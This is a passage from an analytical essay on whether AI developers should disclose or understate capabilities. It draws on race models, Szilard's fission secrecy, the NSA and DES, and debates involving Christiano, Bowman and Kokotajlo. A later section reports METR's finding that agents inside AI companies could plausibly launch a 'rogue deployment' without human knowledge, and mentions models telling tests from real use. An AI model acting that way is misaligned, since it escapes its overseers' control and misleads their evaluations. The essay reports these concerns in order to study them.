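| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced labs that warn after finding a danger | 8% | 12% |
| Other labs that warn after finding a danger | 18% | 27% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Rival's belief that a lab that warns is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Warnings per 1,000 dangerous findings | 120 | 180 |
| Speed-ups per 1,000 dangerous findings | 60 | 135 |

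The reward increases the number of warnings by half, but it more than doubles the number of speed-ups. In both columns, the labs with the most advanced research are the least likely to warn anyone.

The rival's belief that a lab that warns is advanced stays at 40% because any other belief would change how often the rival speeds up. Suppose the reward rises and the rival still speeds up after only half of warnings. Advanced labs then have less reason to hold back, so 22% of them warn, compared with 32% of other labs. The rival would then believe that a lab that warns has a 51% chance of being advanced, which is above its 40% threshold, so it would speed up after every warning. But if it always sped up, only 2% of advanced labs would warn, compared with 22% of the others. Its belief would fall to 12%, so speeding up would be a mistake. The two sides settle only when the rival speeds up after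 75% of warnings, which deters just enough advanced labs to bring its belief back to 40%, where it is indifferent between speeding up and not.

A regulator therefore can't judge a reward scheme by reading the warnings it produces, because the warnings would be as accurate as before and come from the same mix of labs even though the race had sped up. The exact 40% depends on the rival having a single threshold. If rivals differ in how much it costs them to speed up, their belief rises a little with the reward, but less than it would if they didn't react.

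Ding proves that such warnings make an accident less likely if the lab's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of a shared accident. Such a lab will warn only if this protection outweighs the drawbacks of warning, including the loss of its lead and the added danger from a faster rival. If it does warn, the protection must therefore outweigh the added danger.

Outside rewards remove this guarantee. In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points and a speed-up raises it by four. When the reward *b* is 1.4, the rival speeds up half the time, so a warning lowers the risk by one point on average. When *b* is 2.1, the two effects cancel out, and any larger reward makes warnings harmful overall. Publicity counts as a reward, so few real warnings are likely to meet the condition for the guarantee. A small reward may still be worthwhile when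 the lab has little to lose from an accident and would otherwise say too little.

With the same numbers, a duty to publish every dangerous finding would make the rival speed up after every report, because advanced labs produce 60% of the findings, which is above the rival's threshold. Each report would then add a net one point of risk. But if defenders could use the reports well enough that each one lowered the risk by five points instead of three, publishing everything would be safer than relying on voluntary disclosure. A confidential channel can also help. In one of Ding's examples, adding one cuts the share of public warnings that the rival responds to from 61% to 8%.

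### Catching a rival that breaks a pact

Developers who agree to slow down together also need information about each other's capabilities, so that each can tell whether the others are keeping the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop their technology while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. They can race at full speed or "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

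In one version, a firm can't see what its rival has built until the rival deploys it, so a firm that secretly starts to race can build a lead before anyone responds. If a firm developing safely moves at half of full speed, a six-month lag before deployment gives the cheating firm a lead equal to three months' work at full speed, and a one-month lag gives it about two weeks' work. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but the cheating firm keeps its lead.

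How much the lag in detecting cheating matters depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain pacing however quickly they detect cheating, because racing is more profitable. When the risk is high enough, they can sustain it despite any lag. In between, they can sustain it only if the lag is below a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, working inside a developer, could shorten the lag. Transparency of this kind can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing remains a possible outcome at every lag in the model.

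In the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. But real developers use unreleased systems for their own research, as OpenAI did on Navier–Stokes. A hidden system can therefore bring benefits and risks immediately, which probably makes cheating more tempting than it is in the model.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows that faster detection can backfire. In its model, each firm can stop developing for good, and eventually wants to if its rival stops too. If firms are very slow to detect that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to follow its example in time. But when the firms are only moderately sure that their rival is rational, somewhat faster detection can make things worse. Each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped,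 so neither stops first. Once detection is fast enough, a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow promptly, and stopping early becomes possible again.

### What a false low claim would do

None of these models includes a developer that says its system is weaker than it is. The models in Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. fix what each team knows, and Emery-Xu et al. leave voluntary disclosure to later research. In Ding's model, labs can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. In the papers by Fudenberg and Koh, information about a rival sometimes arrives late but is never false. The models mostly compare staying silent with telling the truth, so a defense of understatement can't simply rely on their results.

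The two-team race allows a rough check. For the close pair, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 90% if both teams know the truth. If the leader claims a capability of only 0.3 and the other team believes it, the other team thinks it is ahead by 1.1, so it chooses complete safety and gets a score of 0.4. The leader can then also choose complete safety and win with a score of 0.5, which removes all the risk. This is the best case for understatement in the model. If both teams stay silent, the risk is 25%.

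But the weaker team has the same reason to lie. If it claims to be at 0.3 and the leader believes it, the leader chooses complete safety and gets 0.5. The weaker team can then win by choosing a safety level just below 0.9. Every team benefits when its rivals relax, so each has a reason to claim a low capability whether or not the claim is true. A rival that understands this will learn little from the claim and will have to rely on what it knows about its own capability. The risk would then be roughly the 25% it would have been if the teams had said nothing.

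Understating capability can also do harm when the teams are far apart. The leader at 1.5 gains nothing by doing so to a team at 0.4, because the race is already safe when that team knows the truth. If enmity is below 1, a laggard that believes it has nearly caught up will cut its own safety. It would still lose if the higher score always won, but in the less decisive races that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, it could win by luck after taking few precautions.

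How much rivals would discount low claims depends on how often developers lie, whether others can check, and what happens to a developer that gets caught. The closest model, *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), is about exaggerating danger instead. Two labs each have a private system for detecting danger and decide whether to share its evidence. A lab that discloses selectively to make a danger look more severe can undermine trust in the evidence the labs share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Even a compelling warning may not lead to joint action, because each lab fears losing its place in the race.

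Modest claims could easily raise the same suspicion. The truth about the Euler result could have calmed OpenAI only if OpenAI believed it, and a company that expects its rivals to understate their results would have good reason to doubt it.

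## Secrecy in earlier science: nuclear fission and cryptography

Real secrets leak a little at a time, and outsiders draw conclusions from what is missing. Most formal models of a race omit this process and assume that a competitor either knows its rival's strength or doesn't. Two twentieth-century cases are documented well enough to show how the process works. In 1939 and 1940 physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany, with mixed results. In the 1970s IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept quiet about it for about sixteen years.

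### Szilard's campaign

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, which releases energy. He published the discovery almost at once. If each split also released enough new neutrons, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, and a reactor or a bomb might be possible. In early 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons each split released.

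The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he took out a secret British patent on the idea. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction wouldn't work and that such secrecy was alien to science.

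In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, tried again with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for one. Fermi really did think a chain reaction was unlikely, so he wasn't understating anything.

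On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. Szilard said a cable would follow if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned that Columbia was studying fission, but said nothing about secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March it reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

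Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. On March 15 German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, met Fermi and pressed for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the other two, and asked *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers back.

Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a full plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

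### Why Joliot-Curie refused

The French had several reasons to refuse. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If someone else published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected that manuscripts circulating in four countries would reach Germany anyway.

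Joliot-Curie's group also thought, wrongly, that the secret was already out. In February, an American press release had reported neutrons seen in Washington. Those neutrons appeared seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction, but a second release described the French result as confirming them. The group replied that the plan for secrecy was "very reasonable but comes too late", and then said it would publish.

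The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes the refusal more simply to one letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart, who had the cables and interviewed Joliot-Curie's colleague Lew Kowarski, is probably more reliable.

On April 22 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain the physicist George Thomson warned the government. In Germany three scientists wrote to the authorities. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) dates a secret German meeting on fission to April 29, a week after the paper was published.

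Weart thinks Szilard came "within an inch of success". Only the Paris and Columbia groups were running this kind of experiment, and the pact needed to last only until September, when war broke out and scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. But others were close behind. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission. A successful pact would probably have delayed the German project by months at most.

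### The American embargo

The United States was still neutral, and its physicists kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper in which he concluded that a reactor would probably work, and he asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. He also suggested that the government pay young physicists for holding papers back, since they needed publications to build their reputations. But the government's uranium committee did little, and at one of its meetings an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

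In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element, later named plutonium, fuelled the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the same process. They hadn't realised it was relevant to fission research.

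Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile begun asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee would approve harmless papers and circulate sensitive ones to a few researchers. Breit expected the sensitive papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. Smyth says that the arrangement was purely voluntary and still nominally in force in June 1945.

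Szilard's plan had also protected authors' claims to be first. But Breit's plan worked through the journals, so an American who withheld results no longer had to worry that an American rival would publish. The war had also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such scheme.

### The graphite measurement

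A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Pure graphite, a form of carbon, was the cheapest candidate. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, took Szilard's side and Fermi kept quiet. The American government did learn of the result, through a letter of May 15 to President Roosevelt's aide, and the result strengthened the case for funding a reactor.

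German physicists made their own measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. Ord suggests that impurities in their graphite may have misled them. The physicists turned to heavy water but never got enough of it. It came mainly from one plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

Weart says only that publishing the figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. His caution is justified, because publishing a fact doesn't guarantee that rivals will use it. According to Ord, Soviet physicists worked out how good a moderator graphite is and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but apparently nobody in Germany noticed. A paper by Fermi, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1938, would have been harder to overlook.

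Germany also faced obstacles that knowing the graphite figure wouldn't have removed. Its physicists didn't try the most efficient reactor layout until February 1945. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on Szilard and the later missile race, points out that Germany's leaders decided in 1942 not to attempt anything like the Manhattan Project. The American project employed more than 125,000 people at its peak. Withholding the figure probably slowed Germany's reactor research, but even with the figure, Germany is unlikely to have built a bomb before it lost the war.

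Secrecy about plutonium was even less useful against Germany, because German physicists worked out the idea for themselves in July 1940, about two months after Turner. But the Soviet Union learned of it only in 1943, through spies.

### Flerov notices the silence

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, reports that the lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were working on a bomb. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Flerov joined the air force and tried to keep up with uranium research in his spare time. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* says he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on the subject, which had once appeared regularly. He inferred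 that other countries had classified the work because they were building a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to start its own programme.

Flerov had guessed correctly, but historians don't give the letter much credit for what followed. The New York Review of Books (1995), reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, says it isn't clear whether the letter alone would have made any difference. By then a spy had given Soviet intelligence a British government report that concluded a bomb was feasible. *Bomb geographies*, by the historians Högselius and Klüppelberg, also credits intelligence reports with awakening the Kremlin's interest. The vanished papers offered a clue about American intentions, but the British report gave reasons to think a bomb would work.

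Even that report led to only a small programme, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. The secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, feared that the British had planted the information. Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project by the summer of 1945 but still felt no urgency on the eve of the first American test, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). After the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August, Stalin ordered a crash programme and told its scientific director to ask for anything he needed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

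Ord counts the bomb's feasibility among the most important secrets, because governments hesitated to spend so much on something that might never work. Silence protected that secret until 1945, though it also gave Flerov a clue. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have hidden that they had stopped publishing. They could have kept familiar names in the journals by publishing harmless papers, but this would have taken time from scientists they needed for the bomb.

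The Americans gave away a smaller secret by trying to remove it. In August 1945 they published Smyth's history to show scientists what they could discuss and what they had to keep secret. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission by-products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down, but the editors cut it from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, found the cut, and realised that the problem mattered.

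### IBM, the NSA and the DES cipher

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and its central computer. IBM's team designed a cipher with technical advice from the NSA, and in 1977 the US government adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published every step of the cipher but not the reasons behind its design.

DES uses a secret 56-bit key to turn each 64 bits of text into 64 bits of scrambled text. It repeats the same procedure for 16 rounds, each time mixing bits of the message with bits of the key, then feeding the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes. Each S-box replaces six bits with four.

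The team knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages and follows the difference between them. Suppose two pieces of text are 1010 and 0110, which differ in the first two places. DES mixes in the key by flipping each bit where the key has a 1. If the key is 0011, the pieces become 1001 and 0101, which still differ in the first two places. So even without the key, the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box.

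The S-boxes also turn some differences into others more often than would happen by chance. In one S-box, for example, one input difference leads to the same output difference in 8 of the 32 possible pairs. An attacker who encrypts enough pairs will eventually find one in which the difference followed a likely path all the way through the cipher, and that pair reveals information about the key.

Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) how the team had protected the cipher. The team chose S-boxes in which no more than 8 of the 32 input pairs with a given difference produce the same output difference, and connected them so that a difference would usually spread to several boxes. The best path left to an attacker has about a 1 in 234 chance of holding for two rounds. The attack needs it to hold for twelve,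 which has a chance of (1/234)^6, or about 1 in 160 trillion.

An attacker would therefore have to get the target's own machine to encrypt roughly 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, more than a million gigabytes of text. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who rediscovered the method, reached the same estimate.

### Sixteen years of silence

IBM's researchers knew about the attack by 1974. Coppersmith says that after discussions with the NSA, they kept the design reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack. The attack worked against many ciphers, and revealing it would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

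Outsiders rediscovered the method in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of its ideas to break a simple version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in a paper on breaking the same version with only 20 chosen messages. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by Biham and Shamir, showed that the method could break a shortened, eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Shortly before their later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, went to press, Coppersmith told them that IBM had known about the method all along, and they added a note saying so.

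No outsider published the method for about sixteen years, but that doesn't prove nobody else found it. A foreign code-breaking agency that discovered it in, say, 1980 would have had the same reason to keep it secret.

The silence also made people suspicious. Coppersmith writes that many suspected a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages. By the end of 1976, a Stanford group that included Martin Hellman had worked out several of the design rules by studying the S-boxes. The group could see that someone had chosen the S-boxes carefully, but not whether the aim was to strengthen or weaken the cipher.

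The suspicion was reasonable, because outsiders had no way to know whether the NSA had strengthened or weakened the S-boxes. According to an account quoted in an encyclopedia article in SolarSPELL, an offline digital library, the NSA helped to strengthen them but also tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, which would have made it much easier to find by trying every possible key. The eventual compromise was 56 bits.

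The account of the NSA's reasons for silence comes from Coppersmith, who had helped to design DES and wanted to clear it of suspicion. But anyone can check that the S-boxes resist the attack far better than random tables would, which is hard to explain unless their designers knew about it.

Secrecy may also have done technical harm. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, that needed less text to break DES. Coppersmith conceded that a stricter rule for the S-boxes would have made DES more resistant to it, but as far as he could remember the team had not used one. If IBM had published its rules in 1977, outside researchers might have spotted the gap earlier.

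### Why some secrets lasted longer

| What they withheld | Who had to keep quiet | When others had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of neutrons per fission, March 1939 | Physicists in several countries | April 1939, from the French paper |
| Carbon's low absorption of neutrons, spring 1940 | A few people at Columbia and in government | Soviet physicists published on graphite in 1940; German physicists never corrected their error |
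| The idea of making plutonium, May 1940 | Turner, Szilard and a few others | July 1940 in Germany, early 1941 in Britain, 1943 in the Soviet Union |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | IBM's design team and the NSA | 1990, in open publications |

A secret is easier to keep when few people know it, but only if all of them agree to keep quiet. In March 1939 just two groups had measured the neutrons from fission, and one of them refused to keep its results secret. Coppersmith names ten members of the DES design team at IBM. They worked for the same company, so none of them had to worry that another would publish first.

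How long a secret lasts also depends on how many other people are looking for it. After the discovery of fission, the number of neutrons released was the obvious next thing for physicists to measure. In the 1970s few people outside governments studied how to break ciphers, and the secret came out once more of them did. The situation of AI developers is closer to that of the fission physicists, because several well-funded groups work on similar problems and follow one another's results.

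Outsiders noticed the silence in both cases. Flerov saw that fission papers had stopped appearing during the war and correctly inferred that the research had become secret weapons work. When the reasons for the design of DES's S-boxes were withheld, many people suspected a backdoor, but the design in fact protected against an attack that was still secret. People who keep a secret can't control what others infer from missing information, so they may reveal the secret or be suspected of something worse.

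The cases differed most in how much the public needed the information. Nobody could have used the carbon figure to protect themselves from a bomb. DES users lost little by not knowing about differential cryptanalysis, because IBM had designed the cipher to resist it. Users of weaker ciphers such as FEAL had neither protection nor warning. IBM could have announced that a powerful attack existed without explaining it, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they disclosed in December 2026. But rival code-breakers would then have known that there was something to find.

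### Withholding a fact and publishing a false one

Fermi, Turner and IBM's designers withheld facts, but nothing in Weart's or Coppersmith's account suggests that they published anything false. Szilard came closest to deception, though not about physics, when he asked Turner to delay the plutonium paper. His letter misled Turner about the embargo by implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, when the government had left the matter to the scientists.

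Publishing a false figure for carbon would have been harder to manage than staying silent. The Americans' British allies had also measured graphite wrongly, and the Americans later told them about the mistake. If Fermi had published a false figure that agreed with theirs, the British would have had even less reason to measure again. The Soviet result was also in print in the *Physical Review*, where any careful reader could have compared it with Fermi's and wondered why such a skilled physicist had got it wrong.

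## The argument that candid disclosure makes AI safer

An accurate account of what AI systems can do, unlike Fermi's carbon figure, could help governments and the public protect themselves. In July 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that sharing such information makes AI safer even if it draws more money into the field and speeds up progress.

Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR. In its report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude that summer, the team left out transcripts and details of the agents it had tested, which were models set up to carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. Christiano wanted the team to share more, including results, test tasks and detailed accounts of what models do well and badly. He accepted that some of this would help people build slightly better agents.

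### Christiano's argument

A developer that underestimates its model will probably take too few precautions. For example, the protection a model needs against theft depends on how much harm a thief could do with it. Even a careful developer can make mistakes if it assumes that the model can't tell a test from real use.

A developer that deliberately understates a capability knows the true level, so the danger falls on people who rely on its public figures, such as business customers, other developers and its own staff outside the testing team. Publication can also expose a developer's honest mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case about the risks of automating AI research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR thought was largely uninformative about the overall risk. Anthropic also overlooked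 the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

Christiano expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, at least until an AI system caused a serious incident. He also thought outsiders had the most to learn, since a legislator may have very little sense of what language models can do, while people who work with them every day have a good one. The companies pushing hardest to advance AI were already short of chips and trained researchers, so making them more eager would not speed them up much.

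He believed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent". His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He acknowledged that he had no data for either figure.

Christiano thought disclosure would do little harm by speeding up AI, partly because progress brought forward now can slow progress later. If companies find the easy improvements to agents today, fewer will be left when more money arrives. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day now would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought a day later on, when researchers could study more dangerous systems, was worth about two days now, and perhaps much more.

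If speeding up by one day lets people regain *r* days later, each worth *v* present days, the net effect is *r v* − 1 present days. The table shows this net effect.

| Days regained later | If a later day is worth 1 day now | If it is worth 2 | If it is worth 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

Christiano's central guesses give zero, which fits his stated position. He was ambivalent about speeding up agents and would not do it on purpose, but he did not see it as a strong reason to keep results secret.

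### Researchers who overcorrected for hype

Candour is worth more if people would otherwise underestimate what AI systems can do. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, found language researchers understating these capabilities in print. He defined "underclaiming" as making scholarly claims that imply the best systems are much less capable than they are, and he thought it was often a reaction against hype.

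In one of Bowman's examples, a 2017 paper showed that small additions to a reading test could fool AI systems but not people, lowering the best system's score from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered test, halving the error rate, but prominent papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. He also randomly sampled ten papers that analysed language models at a major 2021 conference. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model that researchers could have swapped in with little effort scored 96%.

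Some low scores came from how researchers built the test. If they collect only questions that a particular model gets wrong, that model is guaranteed to score zero. Bowman points out that they could build such a test against a careful human too, since people disagree about some answers.

Most of these researchers seem to have been careless rather than insincere, so they weren't understating anything in the strict sense. But Bowman also warns against "strategic underclaiming", in which researchers stress a model's limits to discourage companies from using it harmfully. A company that can see that the model works will have little reason to believe the same researchers when they correctly report that it is biased.

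His larger worry was that researchers can't plan for the effects of stronger systems, or persuade anyone else to, if they don't acknowledge how far the current ones have come. The case studies show that researchers misdescribed their field's progress, but not that any government or company prepared less as a result, which would be much harder to establish.

Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it performs well below the best available model, and whether the test was designed to trick it. The hypothetical developer that tested its model without tools could follow this rule by publishing "58%, without tools, and we expect a much higher score with them".

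### The premises in 2026

Some of Christiano's argument depended on the state of AI in 2023. He was writing about existing systems, and the main examples were models such as GPT-4 that a rival's engineers could try for themselves. Developers now do important work with models that nobody outside can use. An engineer at one company may know very little about another's best model, and OpenAI's reaction to the Navier–Stokes rumour shows that such news can still surprise insiders. Rivals and governments therefore both learn more from disclosure than they did in 2023, so its benefits could have grown or shrunk relative to its harms.

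The half-day estimate has held up less well. It assumed that companies were spending billions on larger models and comparatively little on agents, which left easy gains for later. Christiano noted that the figure should be lower, and could even be negative, for areas that already attract heavy investment. Agents are now such an area. If the regained time has dropped from half a day to nothing, and a later day is worth the same as a present one, the harm from acceleration has doubled. His estimate of the benefits would still be 2.5 to 5 times the harm.

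There also isn't much sign yet of the slower progress that was supposed to follow. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. This is weak evidence, because revenue doesn't measure capability and Christiano claimed only that progress would be slower than it would have been otherwise. The doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR reported in November 2026 matters more. If AI does a growing share of AI research, a day gained now also brings forward the tools that will speed up later research. Christiano had considered this, and reckoned that it made lost time harder to regain but later time more valuable, so that the two effects cancelled out.

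Another reason Christiano worried less about better agents was that they worked in steps a human could read and check. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that developers would soon train agents directly on long, complicated tasks and reward them for results, which would make them hard to audit. That prediction looks fairly good. At a workshop in July 2025, an employee of a leading developer described using AI tools to generate about a thousand environments for this kind of training. Habryka still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and Christiano answered that one could reject his point about agents and still accept the rest of his argument.

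The premise about precautions has become stronger. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Underestimating such agents could be a much worse mistake for a developer than misjudging GPT-4.

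### Training very powerful AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once thought that openness would worsen the race. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, for fear of a public backlash, a government shutdown and rivals speeding up.

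In that case a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Nobody else would be able to notice their mistakes. Even if they judged correctly, they would control a technology that could help them seize power.

He answers the race argument by saying that rivals will go about as fast as they can whatever anyone announces, and that China's government will find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This comparison supports him less than it seems to, because the Soviet Union knew about the project from its spies but didn't feel forced to match it with a crash programme until after Hiroshima.

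Kokotajlo wants companies to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) secret but publish their best internal test scores once those scores pass an agreed level. They would also publish their case that the system is safe, let employees criticise it openly, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the safety question.

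One commenter doubted that disclosure would spread power, since whoever sets the system's goals will hold the power, however much the public knows. Another thought there was less to hide than Kokotajlo supposed, because everyone in the field already knows which problems come next, such as longer tasks and better memory.

### Research directions and money for rivals

A third commenter feared that Kokotajlo's measures would greatly speed up other American companies. Rivals could use internal scores and employees' remarks to find the right research and raise very large sums, and they could use outside access to train their own models on the leader's outputs.

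The reply was that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is going on, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype unless a credible source confirms it. On this view, the case for understating capabilities depends on whether companies would spend more on safety if their rivals were further behind, and whether that is worth more than bringing other people into the decision. A further comment was that openness would probably raise spending on safety, but that there was a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would lower it.

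Some evidence supports the worry about funding. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay by someone who wrote one of METR's test tasks, argues that METR's graph of time horizons has probably increased the risk from AI. In January 2026, two partners at Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, cited the graph and wrote that the one exponential curve to bet on was the performance of agents on long tasks. The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, a forecast of steady progress in computer chips that chipmakers came to treat as a schedule they had to keep. Its author is now "less proud" of having contributed, but concedes that governments seem to learn from the graph too.

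Sequoia's post shows that investors read METR's time-horizon graph, but not that they would have invested less without it. A researcher who worked on the graph has replied that if it guided the industry as Moore's law did, companies would be asking METR how to improve their agents and setting target time horizons in their roadmaps.

Evaluators can also publish in ways that help rivals less. In 2023 the testing team reported how many agents had completed each task, so readers could see what AI could do but couldn't rank the companies as easily. METR doesn't colour its graph by company or publish a leaderboard. Unlike understating results, these choices reduce the reward for coming first without hiding what AI can do.

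### What outsiders can see

CSET held a workshop in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups to discuss how far AI was automating AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. To follow this, outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

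Toner and colleagues give several reasons for the gaps. Companies have little incentive to spend money collecting the data, and much of what they do collect, such as how they fit AI into their research, is commercially sensitive. They may also choose what to share in order to attract investors, which would bias the record towards impressive results. Readers can't tell whether a figure is missing because it is low, secret or unmeasured.

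METR points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but most readers had not.

Some useful figures would be fairly easy to collect. The workshop suggested, among other things, measuring the delay between a company's first internal use of a model and the model's public release, and the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2025 METR asked the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to require those developers to be open about how they manage the risks.

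Compulsory disclosure could have drawbacks, though. Workshop participants with government experience said that companies were willing to share information with agencies informally. Strict legal duties might give company lawyers more say over what staff share, and an outdated rule could leave companies reporting the wrong numbers. Toner and colleagues suggest a possible compromise in which companies give detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public.

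Better figures may not produce agreement either. If a model is bad at using a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a basic limit, while people who expect fast progress see a software problem that someone will soon fix. Toner and colleagues found that both camps could explain away most of the evidence that seemed to count against them. This weakens Christiano's hope that clearer information would lead to clearer policy, at least for general measures of progress. Evidence that a model can do something specific, such as break into a bank, is less open to interpretation.

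### Whether anyone can act on the news

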